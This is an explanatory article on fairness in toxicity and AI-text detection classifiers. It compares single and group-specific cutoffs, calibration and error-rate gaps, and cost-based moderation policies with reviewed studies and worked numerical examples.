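A training method can improve BPSN and still widen the gap at the cutoff in use. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained the same small language model in three ways on 160,000 comments and tested it on 20,000. The first version used ordinary training, and the second used reweighting, which gives comments from rare groups more influence. The third used group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever group the model currently handles worst.

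Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups. The table gives results for seven of them, with ordinary training first and reweighting second. The error gap is the share of wrong decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 for comments that mention the group, minus the share for comments that mention none of the groups. The calibration gap is calculated the same way, using the average difference between a comment's score and the observed frequency of toxicity.

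| Comments about | BPSN AUC | Error gap at 0.5 (points) | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 → 0.884 | 19.9 → 21.7 | 0.077 → 0.232 |
| Black people | 0.764 → 0.822 | 16.7 → 22.8 | 0.085 → 0.230 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 0.801 → 0.917 | 16.5 → 12.6 | 0.087 → 0.153 |
| Muslims | 0.823 → 0.910 | 9.3 → 6.9 | 0.061 → 0.092 |
| Men | 0.865 → 0.925 | 5.1 → 5.9 | 0.033 → 0.085 |
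| Women | 0.880 → 0.940 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 0.029 → 0.069 |
| Christians | 0.912 → 0.972 | 3.8 → 1.7 | 0.032 → 0.049 |

The error gap widened for four groups and narrowed for three. Some of these changes are surely noise, because the test set has only 146 comments about black people and 129 about gay and lesbian people. But nothing in the table suggests that a better BPSN reliably brings fairer decisions at a cutoff of 0.5.

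One reason is that reweighting raised BPSN AUC but lowered BNSP AUC. AUC within the groups didn't change, so the model was no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about a group. BNSP AUC fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it, for example from 0.948 to 0.830 for comments about white people. Toxic comments about these groups now scored below harmless background comments more often, which makes the model more likely to miss them. Group DRO had the same effect on both metrics.

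Reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but it raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from roughly 1 comment to 19. If a site automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9, its false positive rate for this group would rise twentyfold, even though both the average score and BPSN had improved. For harmless comments about gay and lesbian people, the share scoring above 0.9 rose from zero to 6.4%.

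Surana argues that unequal calibration is itself unfair, because the same score then means different things for different groups. The evidence for the ordinary model is weaker than it looks, because measured calibration error tends to be too high in small samples, where random deviations in either direction add to it. The smallest group has 83 comments, compared with 18,217 that mention no identity. The lopsided intervals suggest this bias, such as 0.077 to 0.180 around an estimate of 0.085 for comments about black people. The increase under reweighting is more convincing, because the comparison uses the same comments for both models. Group DRO closed the calibration gaps, but mostly by making the scores poorly calibrated for everyone. On comments that mention no group, calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

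Surana considers reweighting the easier of the two fairness methods to defend, which is reasonable for a site that mainly ranks comments for human review. A site that automatically removes comments at a high cutoff has a strong reason to keep ordinary training or choose a different cutoff, because of the false positives above 0.9.

### Plotting the gaps against the cutoff

The most informative check is to plot each gap over every cutoff that the site might plausibly use, and mark the one it does use. For X and Y, the plot would contain these values, in percentage points. A positive gap means a higher rate for Y:

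| Cutoff | Gap in share flagged | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1, up to 0.2 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 5 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.55 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 15 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 10 | 7.8 | 30 |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 7 | 2.2 | 50 |

The exact zeros come from having only four scores per group. A real classifier would give smoother curves but a similar pattern, with the false positive gap larger at low cutoffs and the true positive gap larger at high ones. An auditor who tested only the 0.58 cutoff would call this classifier perfectly fair, but a small update to the model could open a 23-point gap in the false positive rate.

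A useful plot takes five steps:

1. Decide on the measures and the range of cutoffs before looking at the results. The range should include the deployed cutoff, the provider's recommendation, and the best cutoffs under the plausible costs of misses and false alarms.
2. Compute the share flagged, the false positive rate and the true positive rate for each group at every observed score in the range.
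3. Plot the differences with their signs, so that a reader can see which group is worse off, and add 95% intervals.
4. Mark every cutoff that triggers an action. A site may remove comments above 0.9 and send those above 0.6 to moderators, and each cutoff can have different gaps.
5. Repeat the plot whenever the model, the provider or the mix of comments changes.

Choosing the measures early matters because people's judgement of fairness depends on which measures they see. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers to deploy. They saw overall accuracy, then accuracy by group, then how swapping an identity word changed the decisions. Which classifiers they considered fair depended on whether they were looking at groups or at individual sentences.

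The intervals are essential for small groups. At a cutoff of 0.5, the gap of 15 points in true positive rate between X and Y has a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points. With a tenth as many comments, 10 of them toxic in each group, the interval would run from about −13 to 43 points, which includes zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes reporting the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, which is 6 points for the full set and zero for the small one. This keeps auditors from pursuing gaps that may be due to chance, but a zero may only mean that the group was too small to test. The gap of 23.3 points in false positive rate would still have an interval that excludes zero in the smaller set, about 12 to 35 points, because harmless comments are much more numerous.

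If human moderators handle the uncertain cases, the plot should cover the decisions that remain automatic. Surana set aside the 30% of comments on which the ordinary model was least confident. The overall error rate dropped from 5.35% to 0.75%, and the error gap for women and men nearly disappeared. The gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points, because the model was confident in many of its errors on those comments, so they were not set aside.

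## Choosing between one cutoff and separate cutoffs for groups

Groups X and Y had the same share of toxic comments, so equalizing their error rates also equalized their precision and F1. When that share differs between groups, these measures can't all be equal, and whoever sets the cutoffs has to decide which are most important to equalize.

### Unequal prevalence

Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 comments about a third group, Z, are toxic, and that the classifier has the same error rates for Z as for X:

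| | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 2% |
| Toxic comments caught | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.593 | 0.239 |

The classifier treats the two groups alike under equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are the same for both. But nearly half of the flagged comments about X are toxic, compared with one in seven of those about Z. F1 is much lower for Z only because toxic comments about Z are rarer. The classifier would need a false positive rate of 1.8% for Z, instead of 10%, to match X's F1 at the same true positive rate. When prevalence differs, a gap in F1 is therefore poor evidence of unfair treatment.

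Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these quantities. With t and f for the true and false positive rates and π for prevalence, it becomes

f/t = [π/(1−π)] × [(1 − precision)/precision]

This holds for any classifier, because the first bracket is the number of positives per negative and the second is the number of false positives per true positive. If two groups have equal precision but different prevalence, the right-hand side differs between them, so their error rates must also differ, unless the classifier has no false positives.

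Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision requires f/t to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

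The conflict exists even without a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives. They prove that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. The reason is simple:

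1. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its prevalence π.
2. If its positives average a and its negatives average b, then πa + (1−π)b = π.
3. Unless a is 1, this rearranges to b/(1−a) = π/(1−π).
4. If a and b are the same in both groups, π must be the same as well. If a is 1, b is 0 and the scores are perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

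Separate cutoffs can only change which measure is unequal between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with prevalences of 50% and 30%. At a shared cutoff of 0.5, precision is 73.1% for the first group and 68.5% for the second, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its miss rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's. By Chouldechova's equation, the second group's precision then falls to about 54%.

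### Three policies for the same comments

Now suppose the classifier also scores comments about Z too high, as it does for Y. Each row below holds the same share of each group's toxic comments and the same share of its harmless ones:

| Score if about X | Share toxic | Score if about Z | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 71% | 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.7 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.55 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.2 | 0.2% |

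A site could use one raw cutoff for everyone, choose cutoffs that equalize the error rates, or flag every comment whose calibrated probability reaches some level. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, that level is 25%. The results are (X first, then Z):

| Policy | Raw cutoffs | True positive rate | False positive rate | Cost per 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw cutoff | 0.5 / 0.5 | 80% / 95% | 10% / 33% | 150 / 330 |
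| Equal error rates | 0.6 / 0.7 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 150 / 110 |
| One probability cutoff | 0.6 / 0.9 | 80% / 50% | 10% / 2.2% | 150 / 52 |

(Costs are in false alarms.)

Applying one cutoff to all raw scores is the simplest policy. It requires no information about groups and treats comments with the same score the same way. But any bias in the scores carries over into the decisions. For example, *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that, at any given cutoff, a toxicity model flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than those in standard American English.

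Equal error rates give a harmless comment the same chance of removal whichever group it is about, which is a strong argument for them when wrongful removal is the main harm. However, the classifier then flags comments about Z that have a 7% chance of being toxic, but no comments about X with less than a 30% chance.

A single probability cutoff requires the same strength of evidence for both groups. It has the lowest total cost but leaves half of the toxic comments about Z online. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that a single cutoff on risk is optimal without fairness constraints, and that equalizing measures between groups generally requires different risk cutoffs.

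### What equal error rates cost

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* how to equalize error rates across groups without retraining a model. Each group has its own ROC curve, and the site needs an operating point it can reach in every group. Separate cutoffs are enough if the curves coincide, as they do for X and Z. Otherwise, the site may have to choose at random between two cutoffs for the group with the better curve.

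Suppose the classifier's best available point for another group has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.0875. The site could match it by randomly leaving one in eight flagged comments about X online. X's rates would drop from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.0875, but ten more toxic comments about X would stay up, and the other group would gain nothing directly. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in the incentive this creates, because the site can improve decisions for anyone only by improving the model for the group it handles worst.

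They also propose equalizing just one rate across groups, which never requires random choices if the curves are continuous. In lending, they equalize the approval rate among people who would repay. In moderation, the equivalent is to equalize the false positive rate, because people who write harmless comments deserve to have them left alone.

Their test on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 compares all these policies. It assumes a lender who profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting:

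| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs at the same 82% chance | 100% |
| One raw cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Both error rates equal | 80.2% |
| Equal share of each racial group approved | 69.8% |

Using a single cutoff on the raw score cost the lender almost nothing, but creditworthy black applicants had a much harder time getting loans under it. The table shows only what each policy costs the lender, and a regulator might reasonably want the lender to bear that cost.

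### Facebook's case for equal evidence

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes how a team at Facebook approached this choice. They first decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, for each group if necessary. They then check whether the classifier makes that trade-off in practice by measuring the share of true violations among items scored exactly at the cutoff, which they call the implied threshold. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, this share should be 1/(1+r) by Elkan's formula.

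This formula doesn't contain prevalence, so two groups should have the same threshold if each type of error does as much harm in one group as in the other. In one example, a doctor considers missing a cancer four times as harmful as treating a patient unnecessarily, so every patient with a risk above 20% gets chemotherapy. The rule misses 43% of cancers in men but 22% in women because the two groups have different distributions of risk. Equalizing these miss rates would make treatment worse for at least one group, by that group's own standard, without making the other group better off.

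Moderation is harder because a wrongful removal harms the post's author, while a missed violation harms readers. Bakalar and colleagues therefore want the company to decide openly how much weight to give each kind of error. A site may decide that wrongful removals do more harm to one group and give that group a more lenient cutoff, but it should do so deliberately.

The first of their three objections to equal error rates is that the site would have to weigh mistakes differently for each group. With the equal-rate cutoffs above, it acts as if missing a toxic comment were as bad as 2.3 false alarms for X and 12.7 for Z. The site would need a reason to consider abuse of Z over five times as bad as abuse of X.

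Easy items can also distort a group's error rates without changing the decision on any existing comment. If people wrote 900 birthday greetings about X, all with scores near zero, X's false positive rate would drop from 10% to 5%. Bad actors could exploit this by posting obvious abuse. If the classifier misses 20 of a group's 100 violations, and the group's members add 100 that it always catches, the miss rate falls from 20% to 10%. A site committed to equal miss rates would then have to become more lenient towards that group.

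The implied threshold avoids these distortions because it depends only on borderline items. Measuring it takes some care, since few items score exactly at the cutoff. Averaging the labels in a window around it gives too low a result, because low scores are more common. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, with 800 posts near 0.55 (25% violations) and 200 near 0.65 (35%). The average is 27%, but a straight line through the two groups gives 30% at 0.6. Bakalar and colleagues do this in general as follows:

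1. Take labelled posts with scores within a distance d of the cutoff c.
2. Give a post with score s the weight [1 − (|s−c|/d)³]³, so that posts close to the cutoff count most.
3. Fit a weighted straight line to the labels (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) against s − c.
4. Read off the line's value at s = c, and compare it between groups.

With 300 labelled posts spread evenly over the window and a true share of 30%, the 95% interval would extend about six percentage points either way. A sample of that size is enough to tell X's 30% from Z's 7%, but not 30% from 25%.

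*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) takes a similar view from philosophy, arguing that unfair decision procedures are those that apply inappropriate cutoffs, and that miscalibrated scores have the same effect as wrong cutoffs. It adds that calibration isn't enough for fairness. If every comment about X received a score of 0.1, the scores would be calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.25 would remove none of the abuse of X.

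### When the labels are biased

Calibration compares scores with labels that people assign. Suppose 20% of the comments about Z in some range of scores are toxic, but labellers mislabel one in eight of the harmless ones as toxic. The share labelled toxic is then 20% + 80%/8 = 30%, which is the same as for X and exceeds the 25% cutoff. The implied thresholds look equal, but the site is removing comments about Z on weaker evidence.

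Wrong labels are a serious objection to a single probability cutoff, but they are also a problem for equal error rates. If a harmless comment is labeled toxic, removing it counts as correct, so the measured false positive rate is wrong too. Hardt and colleagues warn that the target variable may be unreliable or biased, and that neither passing nor failing their test proves anything about fairness by itself.

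Bakalar and colleagues compare labellers with experts on a sample of posts. They use signal detection theory, which assumes that a labeller forms an impression of how bad each post is and reports those above a personal cutoff. Impressions of harmless posts follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of violating posts follow one with mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1. From the labeller's error rates, we can calculate

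h = Φ⁻¹(1−f)

d = h + Φ⁻¹(t)

r = [(1−π)/π] × exp(d²/2 − hd)

where h is the labeller's cutoff, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the number of false alarms that the labeller treats as equal to one miss.

At 10% prevalence, a labeller with a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% has an r of 3.3. If the same labeller has a false positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 10% for comments about another group, r is 12, so the labeller needs much weaker evidence to flag those comments. The method depends on the experts being right. It also can't detect a biased policy, because the experts apply the same policy.

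### Evidence on separate cutoffs

The clearest recent success is with text length, which a detector can always measure. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors of AI-written text on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, first with one cutoff set on 200-token passages and then with a cutoff for each length:

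| Detector | Tokens | False positive rate, one cutoff | False positive rate, cutoffs by length | True positive rate, cutoffs by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10 | 29.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Binoculars | 200 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 59.1% |
| Log-likelihood | 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 200 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 36.3% |

(False positive rates with cutoffs by length are averages over 300 random splits.)

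Binoculars flags short human texts too often because its score is in effect an average over tokens, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. The log-likelihood detector flags them too rarely because short human texts score lower on average. Setting separate cutoffs by length corrects both problems, but it can't make a weak detector better at telling human text from machine text. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flags human text at least as often as machine text. Janga and Zhan therefore have the system give no verdict at lengths where it catches too little machine text.

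Their cutoffs also give different false positive rates on different kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate was about 5% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news.

Other results are harder to interpret. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) split texts into 60 groups by length, formality, sentiment and a personality type inferred from the writing. Replacing a single cutoff of 0.5 with a learned cutoff for each group reduced the average of five fairness gaps from 0.887 to 0.613, while accuracy fell only from 0.638 to 0.634.

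But the learned cutoffs they list are all above 0.93, while the baseline cutoffs were 0.5 and 0.287, and they did not test one high cutoff for everyone. A higher cutoff flags fewer texts, which can narrow the gaps by itself, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from giving groups separate cutoffs. The largest gap between any two groups is also partly noise, because the 4,779 test texts are split among 60 groups.

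*READER* (2026) found that most existing detectors lose accuracy when a single cutoff replaces separate cutoffs for each domain. But it chose both kinds of cutoff on the test data, which favours separate cutoffs because they are more flexible. *MoSEs* (2025) uses no fixed groups and estimates a cutoff for each text from its linguistic features.

In toxicity detection, Surana tried to narrow error gaps by searching for a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 for each identity group:

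| Comments about | Error gap at 0.5 (points) | Error gap with separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 11.2 |
| Christians | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Women | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Men | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The changes are small and go in both directions. Surana attributes this to the model giving some harmless comments extremely high scores, mixed in with those of toxic comments, so no cutoff can separate them. The samples are also small, and a cutoff chosen on validation data may not suit the test data. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) compares six ways of setting cutoffs for male and female voices in audio deepfake detection. It makes the general point that a different cutoff can change error rates but not the shape of the ROC curve.

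Separate cutoffs can also be the wrong fix. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But 8 of its 13 false positives for black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark tested only for some groups. Raising the cutoff for every comment about black people would let more real abuse through to address a problem with a few words.

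### Unknown, small and overlapping groups

A site can't apply a group's cutoff without knowing who belongs to the group. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that someone checking a student's essay usually doesn't know that student's writing characteristics. This makes it hard to follow Janga and Zhan's advice that non-native writers need their own calibration. Bakalar and colleagues report that missing data has kept them from doing some fairness analyses, and that inferring sensitive characteristics is likely to produce far more errors than asking people about them.

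Moderation systems can infer the group from words in a comment, but this is crude because a comment may mention several groups. Surana assigned such comments to the first group mentioned. Commenters might also add or remove identity words to get a more lenient cutoff.

It is hard to tell whether groups need separate cutoffs when the groups are small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system, found a false positive rate 8 points higher for items of unknown language (2 errors on 12 safe items) than for English ones (4 on 46). In a simulation, the chance of detecting a real gap of that size was about 11%. One more or one fewer error among the 12 items would change their rate by 8 points, so a cutoff tuned on them would mostly fit noise.

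The problem grows quickly when groups are defined by several characteristics at once. Four characteristics with five values each produce 625 combinations, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes separate cutoffs as impractical at that scale. One compromise is to start with a shared calibration and adjust it for a group only when there is enough data to show that the group differs.

Choosing a cutoff by race or sex can count as unlawful discrimination in areas such as lending and employment, even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group, and the rules vary between countries. A single probability cutoff raises the same legal question if the calibration uses group membership, because it still produces different raw-score cutoffs for different groups. Grouping comments by length or subject is less direct than grouping authors by a protected characteristic, but a company should get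 legal advice before doing either.

### Human review between two cutoffs

A site doesn't have to decide every case automatically. In the system that Bakalar and colleagues describe, the model removes the most obvious bullying and sends other suspicious posts to people. This requires two cutoffs, and their positions follow from the costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that a comment is toxic, let a miss cost r false alarms, and let a review cost v. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

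| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Remove automatically | 1 − p |
| Send to review | v |
| Leave online | rp |

Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between v/r and 1 − v, which is 8.3% to 75% when r = 3 and v = 0.25. Reviewers would see 170 of the 1,000 comments about X and 32 of those about Z, and the site would remove nothing automatically. The total cost would fall from 150 to 102.5 for X and from 52 to 38 for Z. If a review cost 0.75, the two cutoffs would meet at 25%, and at that cost or higher, review would not be worthwhile.

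Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may share the biases of the people who labelled the training data. They also see only the comments the model sends them, so they would miss confident errors like those Surana found on comments about white people. A site should therefore send reviewers a random sample of the comments it removed or left online automatically, as well as the uncertain ones. The site also needs the reviewers' labels for this sample to measure each group's error rates and implied thresholds.

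### Rechecking after a model update

A new model can change what a score means for one group and not for another, even if overall AUC barely changes. For example, Surana's reweighting gave some harmless comments about gay and lesbian people scores above 0.9, while the ordinary model had scored none that high. A site that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would have started deleting them after switching models, even with the same cutoff.

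A single correction for all groups may not fix poor calibration for some of them. Surana tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by one number before turning them into probabilities. For all three versions of the model, the best number was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Yet scores for the identity groups were poorly calibrated in the ordinary and reweighted versions.

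Before switching models, a site should run the old and new versions on the same recent labelled comments and compare each group's error rates, share of comments flagged and implied thresholds at both cutoffs. If the implied thresholds have moved, the site needs to recalibrate the scores and set the raw cutoffs again.
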